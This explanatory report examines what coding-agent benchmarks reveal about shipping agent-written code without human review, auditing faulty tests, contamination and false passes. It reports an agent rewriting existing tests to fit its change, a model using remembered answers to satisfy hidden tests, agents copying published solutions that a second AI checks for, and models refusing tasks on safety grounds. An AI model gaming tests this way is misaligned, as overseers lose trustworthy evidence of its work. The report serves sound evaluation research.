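# Evaluating autonomous coding agents: what benchmark scores say about shipping code without human review

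## Coding agents, and what it means to ship code unsupervised

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps towards a goal. It runs the code it has written, reads the error messages and tries again, whereas a chatbot prints code for a person to paste elsewhere. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools on his blog, bases his short definition on that loop, in which a model writes code and tools then compile, execute or test it.

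The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and working loop, and it affects how reliably the whole system works. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) complains that people evaluate agents as models and then deploy them as systems.

Most comparisons between coding agents rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks. A grader works out what share of the tasks each agent solved. SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark. Jarmak notes that people with time to review code were already scarce before agents began producing it, so organisations that use agents eventually ask whether they could ship some changes unsupervised, which means putting them into live use without a person having examined them. Whether a benchmark score could ever justify this depends on what the score is evidence for, which is easiest to see by following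 one bug.

### One bug, from report to release

On a Saturday in October 2025, an engineer on Microsoft's .NET team skimmed a backlog of open bug reports on a phone and assigned more than twenty of them to an agent. Microsoft published the engineer's account in March 2026. .NET is a platform that other companies use to build software, and its core is in a public repository, which stores a project's code and the history of its changes.

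One report described a fault in the part of .NET that handles JSON, a common text format for data. The code was not thread-safe, meaning it could go wrong when two threads of a program used the same object at the same time. As a result, a lookup occasionally failed, and bugs like this are tedious to track down by hand. The engineer included a suspected cause and a rough idea of the fix in the instructions.

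The agent was GitHub's Copilot, in the version that GitHub, which hosts the repository, now documents as Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it works in its own temporary computing environment, where it can explore the code, edit files and run the project's automated tests, which are small programs that run part of the software and check the result. The agent makes its edits on a branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main code unchanged, and each session has a hard limit of 59 minutes. In this case the agent wrote the fix and added a regression test, which will fail if the same bug returns.

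It then opened a pull request, a proposed change to the repository that people can review, accept or close. Copilot cloud agent asks for a review when it finishes, and GitHub advises the reviewer to treat the result like any other contributor's work, by requesting changes in a comment, editing the code directly, or approving it. By default, a second AI system, called a review agent, has already checked the code and reported any problems it found. In the .NET repository, every pull request gets an AI review, whoever wrote the code.

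A maintainer decides whether to merge a pull request, which means accepting it into the project's main code. The maintainer spent about ten minutes on the thread-safety fix, most of that time on two minor cleanups, and merged it.

The merged fix had not yet reached any user. Microsoft releases a new version of .NET once a year and servicing updates every month, so a merged change can wait some time before anyone outside the project runs it. A company with a website can deploy a change, putting it onto the machines its customers use, within minutes of the merge. *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment* (2010) distinguishes continuous delivery, in which the software is always ready to release and the business chooses when, from continuous deployment, in which every change that passes the automated tests goes to users. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, adds that continuous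 deployment suits web services and cannot work for firmware or mobile apps.

Continuous deployment releases merged code to customers without a person deciding to release it. If an organisation also lets pull requests merge automatically once the tests pass, an agent's fix for a reported bug can reach customers without anyone reviewing or approving it.

After deploying a change, the team can keep it, repair it with a further change, or revert it, which means undoing it with a later change. Any of these can happen long after the reviewer has forgotten the pull request.

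### Five claims about one change

Someone could make five claims about the thread-safety fix: it passed the tests, a maintainer would accept it, a maintainer merged it, it kept working after the merge, or it would have been safe to deploy without human review. People discussing coding agents often treat these claims as interchangeable, but each needs different evidence.

The easiest claim to establish about a change is that it *passes the tests*, because a computer can check this thousands of times. In most benchmarks, a grader runs tests that the agent has not seen (hidden tests) and reports the share of attempts it accepted (the pass rate). Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to check, so a wrong solution can pass (a false pass). A correct solution can also fail if the tests are too narrow (a false rejection). Jarmak describes a run that looks successful, in which the tests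 pass and a reviewer is reading a short, tidy change. The record of that run may still not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered, or whether a second run would have produced the same code.

Whether *a maintainer would accept it* also depends on judgement about everything the tests leave out. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge agents' code and sort their objections into three categories: the change does not do its job, it breaks other code, or the code is poor. A maintainer can also decide that the project does not want the change. In another of the .NET reports from that Saturday, someone asked for the software to treat an odd text-search pattern as an error, though it had always accepted it. The agent found the right places, made small, clean edits,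 and rewrote the existing tests to match. When the engineer read the rewritten tests, they realised that the old behaviour was deliberate and that the original tests were there to record it. The engineer closed both the pull request and the bug report, although nothing was wrong with the code itself.

A merge is an event, whereas acceptability is an opinion. Merging also shows commitment, because someone with authority put the change into the project and will have to deal with the consequences. But a merge is less clear evidence about the agent than it seems. The merged version often includes changes that reviewers asked for, so the agent's first attempt might have been unacceptable. A hurried maintainer may also merge something that a careful one would refuse. And good changes can go unmerged for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a colleague having fixed the same bug first.

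A change has *held up* if it also keeps working over time and in real use. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) studies whether merged changes stay stable or need bug fixes later, which the merge itself does not show. One measure software teams already use is the change fail rate, which Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, typically a rollback to the previous version or an urgent repair called a "hotfix". Another is the rework rate, the share of deployments that a team had not planned and made because of an incident in live use. Reverts are easier to count from outside the team, but the count depends on the method. Microsoft looks for merged pull requests with "revert" in the title that refer to an earlier one, and acknowledges that this may miss some. A change can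 also go a year without a reported problem because it is sound, because hardly anyone runs that part of the program, or because nobody has found its security hole yet.

An agent's record on reviewed changes can't directly show whether it is safe to deploy without review, because reviewers reject or repair some changes that would have failed. Better reviewers therefore make the agent's record look better. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent opens 100 pull requests. Reviewers reject 20 and merge 80, and 2 of the 80 later fail in production, a failure rate of 2.5%. If 8 of the 20 rejected changes would also have failed, shipping all 100 without review would produce 10 failures, four times the recorded rate. The rate would be even higher if reviewers had also repaired some of the 80 merged changes that would otherwise have failed.

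Safety also depends on how bad the failures are, a factor missing from the other claims. A misaligned button and a corrupted customer database each count as one failed change. An organisation can tolerate many failures like the misaligned button if it can undo them in minutes.

### Submitting code and acting on live systems

GitHub limits Copilot cloud agent to submitting code. According to GitHub's documentation on the agent's risks, the agent can push to only one branch, cannot approve or merge a pull request, and works behind a firewall that restricts its internet access. The person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either, so if a project requires an approval, someone else must give it.

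An agent that is only meant to submit code could act through that code if the repository runs it without review. Many repositories run workflows, automated jobs that start when a new change arrives, and some of those jobs hold passwords and access keys. By default, these jobs wait until a person with write access has reviewed the agent's code and clicked a button. Administrators can turn the wait off, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code from the agent may then gain write access to the repository or access its secrets.

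Other agents start much closer to live systems. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot can run commands and change files from a developer's terminal, though it prompts for permission before each action and is restricted to the current folder. Some organisations also give an agent credentials, the passwords and keys that open a cloud account or a production database (the one the live service runs on). The possible damage then depends on what the agent can access. Jarmak points out that a warning in the agent's instructions does not reduce that access.

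Submitted code still has several safeguards if nobody reads the change: the project's tests run, the team can release to a few users first, and a revert restores the old code. But a command to a live database takes effect when the agent issues it, and reverting code does not bring back deleted records. A benchmark that grades only the finished code provides no evidence about how an agent uses such commands.

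An agent's permission to access production is separate from its permission to ship code without review. An agent with no credentials still ships unsupervised if the company using it merges and deploys its code automatically, while one with full production access can be closely supervised if a person reads and approves every command.

### What a score would have to forecast

Predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts the outcome that people use it to forecast. A university that admits students by entrance exam, for example, assumes that people who do well in the exam will do well in the degree. An exam can be hard, fair and carefully marked and still forecast very little about how students will do. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames predictive validity as the question of whether an evaluation score predicts performance in real deployment.

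Whether a benchmark's scores predict later outcomes is a separate question from whether its tasks cover the subject. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, call coverage content validity. They point out that a benchmark of finished solutions may show that an agent can implement things without showing that it can understand requirements, review code or maintain an existing system. Better coverage would probably help prediction, but showing that scores predict outcomes requires comparing them with what happened later.

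A benchmark score might predict which of two agents is more reliable, or it might predict *f*, the share of an agent's shipped changes that cause a failure in live use. An organisation that ships *N* changes a month should expect about *f* × *N* failures. Suppose agent A scores 80% on a benchmark, agent B scores 70%, and A really is more reliable. Those facts are equally consistent with *f* being 0.1% for A and 0.2% for B, or 3% and 6%. At a thousand changes a month, A would cause about one failure in the first case and thirty in the second. The ranking is enough for choosing which agent to buy, but deciding whether to stop reviewing requires knowing *f*. Subtracting the score from 100 does not give *f*, because the company's own tests would catch some of the failed attempts, which would waste only computing time, while some of the passing ones would do harm.

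Image recognition has a well-studied precedent. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark that dominated that field in the 2010s. Models scored worse on new pictures collected the same way, but their ranking held. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that such a benchmark supports claims about rankings much better than claims about absolute error rates.

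Rankings of coding agents may be even less stable. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives two reasons to doubt rankings of language models in general. Nobody can control what a model saw in training, so the top model may have won only because its training prepared it better for the test. And when a benchmark combines many kinds of task into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the top ones.

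Forecasting a failure rate requires more. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe several steps between a score and a decision, any of which can fail. First, the score has to carry over to further tasks of the same kind, which requires a fair and large enough sample of tasks that the model has not met before. It also has to hold on other collections of tasks, and those tasks have to represent the work itself. Finally, the decision rule (for example, ship if the score exceeds some threshold) has to reflect the real costs and benefits and must not damage the wider system.

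Benchmark scores look like an especially unreliable guide to how an agent will perform on a company's own code. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) warns that proprietary systems, changes across several repositories and work that depends on internal documents may all differ from public benchmark tasks, and that an agent's behaviour may change after an update to the model or its harness. The company will also run the agent in a different environment from the benchmark's. Gorinova, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* that benchmarks pair the agent with one fixed environment and report a single pass rate.

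The evidence therefore has to show how often a particular agent's changes would do harm in a particular organisation if nobody read them before they went live, how bad that harm would be, and whether anyone could have predicted this from the agent's benchmark score.

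## How benchmarks score agents by running tests

A coding benchmark needs programming tasks and a way to mark the answers without a person reading them. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took both from the archives of open-source projects, where programmers had already fixed thousands of reported bugs and written tests for the fixes. Many later benchmarks copy this method or keep its central idea, that a change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

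### From a merged fix to a graded task

When a programmer fixes a bug in a well-run project, the pull request usually contains both the fix and new tests for it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (GitHub's word for a bug report or feature request) and changed test files. A script then split each pull request. Edits to files with a word like "test" in their path became the hidden tests, and the remaining edits became the reference solution, the human-written change that the benchmark treats as correct.

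The researchers then set the repository back to its state just before the fix, added the hidden tests and ran them. They added the reference solution and ran the tests again. They kept a task only if at least one test failed on the first run and passed on the second. They also dropped tasks whose tests used functions that the fix had created, because nobody could guess the functions' names. This left 2,294 tasks. The median task has one test that failed before the fix and passed after it, and 51 that passed both times, which check that existing features still work.

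The model receives the old code and the text of the issue, including any comments posted before the original programmer started submitting work. Later comments might give away the answer, so the researchers cut them. Once the model has produced a change, the grader resets the repository, installs the software, adds the hidden tests, applies the change and runs the tests. The model solves the task only if the failing tests now pass and the others still do.

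Under this all-or-nothing marking, a change that fixes none of the target tests scores zero whether or not it also breaks working code, a difference that would matter to anyone shipping it. Jimenez and colleagues found that between 60% and 70% of such changes had no effect on the other tests, while the rest broke something that used to work.

One of the tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from code. A user reported that Sphinx formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The report pointed to the suspect code and gave examples that reproduced the fault. The human fix made the relevant function check the setting first, then format the section the way Sphinx already formatted ordinary parameters.

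SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained, edited the right function but wrote it as though the setting were always on. The change would probably have satisfied the user who filed the report, but it also altered the output for everyone who had the setting off. One of the hidden tests compared the documentation produced with the setting off against the expected text, so the model failed the task. The grader caught the mistake because somebody on the Sphinx project had written a test for that case.

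### The original set, Verified and Pro

In the first experiments, in October 2023, a search program picked out files that seemed relevant to the issue, and the model wrote its change in one attempt without running anything. This setup did not use an agent. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It solved 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human fix had edited, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

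By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI also found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user pointed out that a function ignored an option called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the option, and the test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they chose in the pull request discussion. The agent can't see the discussion or the test.

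OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. Overall, OpenAI removed 68.3%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed tasks that nobody could solve.

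Agents doubled that score within a year. In July 2025 the SWE-bench project announced that mini-SWE-agent, a harness of only 100 lines of Python, had reached 65% on Verified. Claude 3.7 had already scored 70.2% with a custom harness, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. It also reports that 87% of the 500 tasks are bug fixes and that nearly half of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django. The people who screened the tasks thought an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of them within an hour. Those estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers try four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are too few to be sure.

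SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025, scores agents the same way, but on a wider range of software. Berndt and colleagues count 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 11 public, 12 withheld from publication and 18 owned by companies. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's post *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI has since withdrawn its support for Pro, as it had for Verified in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Anthropic still reported a Pro score for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

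### The benchmarks in use in late 2026

In October 2026, Berndt and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks across the launch reports for Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Verified was no longer among them, and only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appeared in all three reports. DeepSWE has 113 tasks for 91 open-source repositories. People wrote the tasks from scratch and the tests by hand, so there is no merged fix for an agent to remember. SWE-bench Multilingual applies the original method to nine programming languages. In Vibe Code Bench, agents build a whole web application, which a browser-operating agent then tries out. FrontierCode also checks whether a maintainer would merge the code.

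In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a command line instead of only editing a repository. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and tests (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026). Current tasks include "live-database-cutover", "payments-pipeline-fix" and "satb-audio-transcription". Some of these are closer to operating a live service than anything in SWE-bench, although the agent works in an isolated container where its mistakes cannot affect real customers.

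The maintainers of Terminal-Bench keep replacing its tasks as agents improve. Agents scored below 65% on version 2.0, which came out in November 2025. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, which raised the score of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, by 12.1% (Terminal-Bench, 2026). GPT-6 Astra later reached 87.4% on that version, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. By then version 3.0 was out, with 74 harder tasks, and the best models scored about 34% on it.

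Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed in August 2026. It removed eight tasks, two of them because the latest models solved them on every attempt. It also fixed 19 others and gave agents eight hours for each task. GPT-6 Astra scores 58.2% on this version, 29 points below its score on 2.1, a drop that reflects the harder tasks.

Terminal-Bench 4.1 keeps the 66 tasks of 4.0 and changes only the programs that grade them. Under the project's numbering, a change from 4.0 to 4.1 means regrading old attempts without rerunning the agents. The scores below are for 4.0 as of 22 October 2026 and come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. The Terminal-Bench team runs the leaderboard experiments with grants from several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

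| Model | Harness | Effort setting | Tasks solved | Cost of full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | max | 64.8% ± 3.1 | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | max | 61.8% ± 2.9 | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | max | 58.2% ± 2.8 | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | max | 58.2% ± 3.1 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | max | 57.9% ± 3.8 | $6,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | xhigh | 37.6% ± 3.5 | $3,700 |
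| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | high | 19.1% ± 3.4 | $1,800 |

The margins cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks. If the 66 tasks were a random sample of a larger pool, the choice of tasks would add a standard error of up to √(0.6 × 0.4 / 66), or about 6 percentage points, to a score near 60%. The table therefore clearly separates Opus 5.5 from Grok 4.7, but gives little evidence about which of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Fable 5.1 is best. The order also depends on the subject. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses scientists' workflows, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Opus 5.5 at 63.3%.

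Some organisations combine several benchmarks into one number. The best-documented example is the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the November 2026 version is an equally weighted average of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a 132-task version of FrontierCode, and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which has 124 questions about how existing code works. Only the Terminal-Bench part relies on tests alone. In the question-answering part, the agent writes no code to ship and fails if it changes the repository's files.

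Artificial Analysis revised the index seven times between May and November 2026. Its code-writing component was first a selection of hard SWE-bench Pro tasks, then DeepSWE, then FrontierCode, so an agent's index scores from May and November are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* also warns that two agents with similar scores on the same version of the index can have different strengths.

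### How the test conditions change a score

A model's score depends heavily on its harness. SWE-bench Lite is an easier selection of the original tasks. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 had scored 2.7% on it with an early harness that only retrieved files, and 28.3% with a harness called CodeR.

The gaps between harnesses are smaller for recent models but can still change the ranking. Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead when each model ran in its maker's harness, but slightly behind when both ran in Terminus 2. Neither lead is large compared with the margin of error, which is about two points on each score. The Center for AI Safety runs every model in Terminus 2 when it tests on SWE-bench Pro. This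 makes the comparison between models fairer, but a company that buys Codex or Claude Code gets a different system from the one tested.

Most agents also have an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Snorkel AI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of using ordinary computer programs, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.33% at "max" effort and 36.89% at "high". The leading Terminal-Bench entries all ran at "max", so a company that uses a cheaper setting may not get the same results. Published scores may also reflect the most favourable harness. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists only the result from the best-performing harness for each model version.

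An agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of four tasks. It passes task A three times, B twice, C once and D never. Its pass@1, estimated by averaging all the attempts, is 6/12, or 50%. Its pass@3 is 3/4, or 75%, because it solved A, B and C at least once.

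Artificial Analysis runs three attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and reports pass@1, which is closer to what a company gets when it asks for a fix once. To benefit from the higher pass@3, the company would need a way to pick the correct change for task C from the two wrong ones. The benchmark does this with hidden tests, which do not exist for a newly reported bug. Some harnesses make several attempts internally and submit the one they rank highest, which Brand and Denain point out raises the score and the cost.

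Fair rules for internet access are harder to set. Programmers look things up, so an agent without a connection is at an unusual disadvantage, but the solutions to many benchmark tasks are online. On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis allows agents to install packages and read documentation, but gives zero to any attempt that copies a published solution. A second AI system checks the full record of every passing attempt for copying. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself still passes. The score therefore depends partly on which uses of the internet the evaluators allow and how reliably the second system detects violations.

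A model's score can include another model's work. When a model refuses a task on safety grounds, some harnesses pass the task to a different model, and Artificial Analysis counts the finished attempt like any other.

### What benchmarks record about their tasks

A company deciding whether a score applies to its own code would want results for similar tasks. Berndt and colleagues checked whether benchmarks record enough about their tasks to identify similar ones. They could compare seven of the nine benchmarks. Of those, six name the repository each task comes from, four state the programming language, and only two record difficulty. Terminal-Bench gives an estimate of how long an expert would take, and SWE-bench Pro marks some tasks as hard. Earlier studies that they cite found that agents do worse on complex fixes and in large repositories, so an average over unlabelled tasks could be far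 too optimistic for a company with a large, complex codebase.

They also looked at what eight of the nine benchmarks are meant to measure. This is stated explicitly only for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. For the others, one of the researchers inferred it from the tasks, labeling SWE-bench Pro, for example, "software development capability". Seven of the eight report a pass rate as a main result. The study is preliminary, and the researchers do not claim that any of the benchmarks is invalid. But buyers have no stated claim to check against the tasks if a benchmark's makers never say what its score is meant to measure.

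### What the format leaves out

Every SWE-bench task comes from a change that maintainers merged, so the right response is always to change the code. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalise an agent that never questions a request. It could not have included the .NET bug report that an engineer closed after realising the old behaviour was deliberate.

Vague requests are also rare in Verified. OpenAI's screeners removed them, reasonably, since a test cannot fairly grade the answer to a request that has several reasonable interpretations. But working programmers often receive vague requests and have to find out what the person wants before writing any code. Brand and Denain therefore call the remaining tasks a somewhat biased sample of real work.

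The agent also gets no feedback from a maintainer. In the scikit-learn task, a human contributor could have learned about the required warning from a pull request comment and added it in a minute. The benchmark score can therefore understate how well an agent would do in a project where people review its work and answer its questions. The lack of feedback is realistic, though, for code that ships without review.

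SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request edited, so a change can pass even if it breaks a part of the program those files don't test. A company that runs its full set of tests before merging would catch some of these failures. Jimenez and colleagues also warned in 2023 that running tests was not enough to guarantee reliable code, because the models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones.

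SWE-bench stops once the tests have run, so nobody releases the change to users, watches for errors or has to undo it. Terminal-Bench can include a database migration, but only as an exercise in a container with prepared data, where a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the computing bill.

Nobody has to maintain the code after it is graded. The grader resets the repository before each SWE-bench task, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier code. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that human fixes often improved the structure of the surrounding code and prevented future problems, while the models solved only the immediate problem, with little regard for the project's conventions. Tests written for a single fix don't measure that extra work, even if it would have made later changes easier.

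## Audits of the benchmarks: faulty tests, remembered answers and cheating

A pass is good evidence that an agent can fix bugs only if the tests accept correct code and reject wrong code, and only if the agent worked out the fix itself. In 2026 several groups checked whether the most popular benchmarks met these conditions. They found many faults, even in the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had already screened.

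### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

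The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests for 35.5% of the tasks accepted only one way of writing the fix, and those for 18.8% checked for features that the task description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

One faulty task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types programmers have declared. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the original programmer chose and the task description does not mention. A solution with the same logic but a different function name fails before any test runs. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, is based on a pull request that fixed three bugs. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

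The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500. Tests for the tasks that o3 solved reliably are unlikely to reject most correct solutions, but they could easily accept wrong ones, and an audit of only the tasks o3 struggled with would miss those. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

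### Remembered answers

Contamination means a model's training data included benchmark tasks or their solutions. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the projects are public and people discuss them widely online.

OpenAI first noticed the problem of remembered answers in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from Django, check for an option named "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this option around version 4.1, and decided to include it because "hidden tests will check new behavior".

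To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the answers, and it was given 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce them. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced the reference solution, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including its line numbers, from little more than the task's ID.

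These exchanges show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this adds to a score. A model that can recite a fix when asked may not use it when working on the bug, or may have been able to solve the task without it.

Contamination distorts scores most when tests are too strict, because the score then partly measures memory. An agent that has never seen the pylint fix can write correct code and still fail, while one that remembers the function's name passes.

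OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists contamination first among the problems Pro was meant to solve. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination than with Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

The recommendation lasted five months. Scores on Pro's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

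In the first review, AI agents explored each repository, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. They did this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

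Three of the four kinds of fault mostly make agents look worse than they are: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements the tests enforce, and descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that check too little of the requested feature, makes agents look better because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose it as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

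OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. According to the software vendor Morph, Scale released a second version of Pro with 642 validated tasks in September 2026.

OpenAI sells models that compete on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But it also published evidence against its own models, and outside researchers have since reached similar conclusions about strict tests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read each task's description and tests and decide whether the tests would reject a reasonable, correct fix. Both judges thought they would for 35% of the public Pro tasks and 23% of Verified. On tasks whose status was known from human audits and agents' results, the pair caught 89% of the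 over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The 4% comes from Verified alone, so the figure for Pro is less certain.

### How grading errors change a score

Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's attempts are really correct. The grader wrongly rejects a share *a* of the correct attempts and wrongly accepts a share *b* of the incorrect ones. The published score is then:

observed score = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

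Suppose there are 100 attempts, with *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.15. The tests accept 54 of the 60 correct attempts and 6 of the 40 wrong ones. The score is 60%, the same as perfect tests would give, but 6 of the 60 passes are wrong. If a company shipped every passing change, one in ten would be faulty, and the company could not tell this from the score.

The formula also gives a maximum score, because an agent that is always right scores only 1 − *a*. OpenAI's two reviews of Pro found that 23% to 25% of tasks had faults likely to make correct solutions fail, not counting tasks whose main fault was weak tests. If those tasks failed every correct solution, a perfect agent would score about 75% to 77%, but a real model had already scored 80.3%. Perhaps many of the tests fail only some correct solutions, or agents are good at guessing requirements that the task descriptions leave out.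 Agents could also have remembered those details or found them on the internet.

### Wrong code that passes, and correct code that fails

Several studies have estimated how often wrong code passes the tests, and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two early ones. In the first, 12.75% of 251 changes from an agent using GPT-4 passed the tests but were wrong. The second covered three systems on Verified and found that, on average, 7.8% of their passing changes were wrong.

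*UTBoost* (2025) added AI-written tests to SWE-bench and corrected the program that reads the test results. These changes exposed 169 wrong passes on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 176 on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched more thoroughly for gaps in the tests. They first had a model write tests for the parts of the program that the reference solution affected but the existing tests did not run. They then had a model write deliberately faulty versions of the reference solution that still passed the tests, and write a new test to catch each one.

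Researchers used new tests to recheck 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the average fall was 14.56 points. The UTBoost tests had rejected only 105 of the same changes. The measured rate of false passes therefore depends heavily on how thorough the tests are, and both sets may have missed other errors.

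Some of the wrong passes came from a Django task about connecting to a database. The human programmer's fix converted the password to text before handing it to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so it passed 25 changes that left out the conversion. Those changes would fail for anyone whose settings stored the password as a number.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected changes by hand. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed unusual ones. Some of these mistakes might never affect a user, so 20% is not an estimate of how often deployed changes would cause trouble. The figure is still worrying for a company that relies on its own tests, because the company will not have the hidden tests that the benchmark has for each bug.

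Stronger tests can also be too strict. The researchers inspected their new tests and corrected those for 53 tasks, which had demanded details specific to the reference solution. If they had excluded those tasks instead, the new tests would have rejected 1,683 changes, about 15%. Stronger tests also lowered scores on a harder benchmark, by an average of 16.46 points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

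Aggarwal and Hu ran the opposite experiment on Verified. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests their judges had flagged, then regraded 2,186 changes that had failed only the tests for the requested fix, all from the top 30 submissions. With the looser tests, 1,331 (61%) passed. In one Django task, users could crash a date field by submitting an enormous year. According to the description, a fix only has to stop the crash, but the test requires the exact output "0-0-0". A fix therefore fails if it returns the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates.

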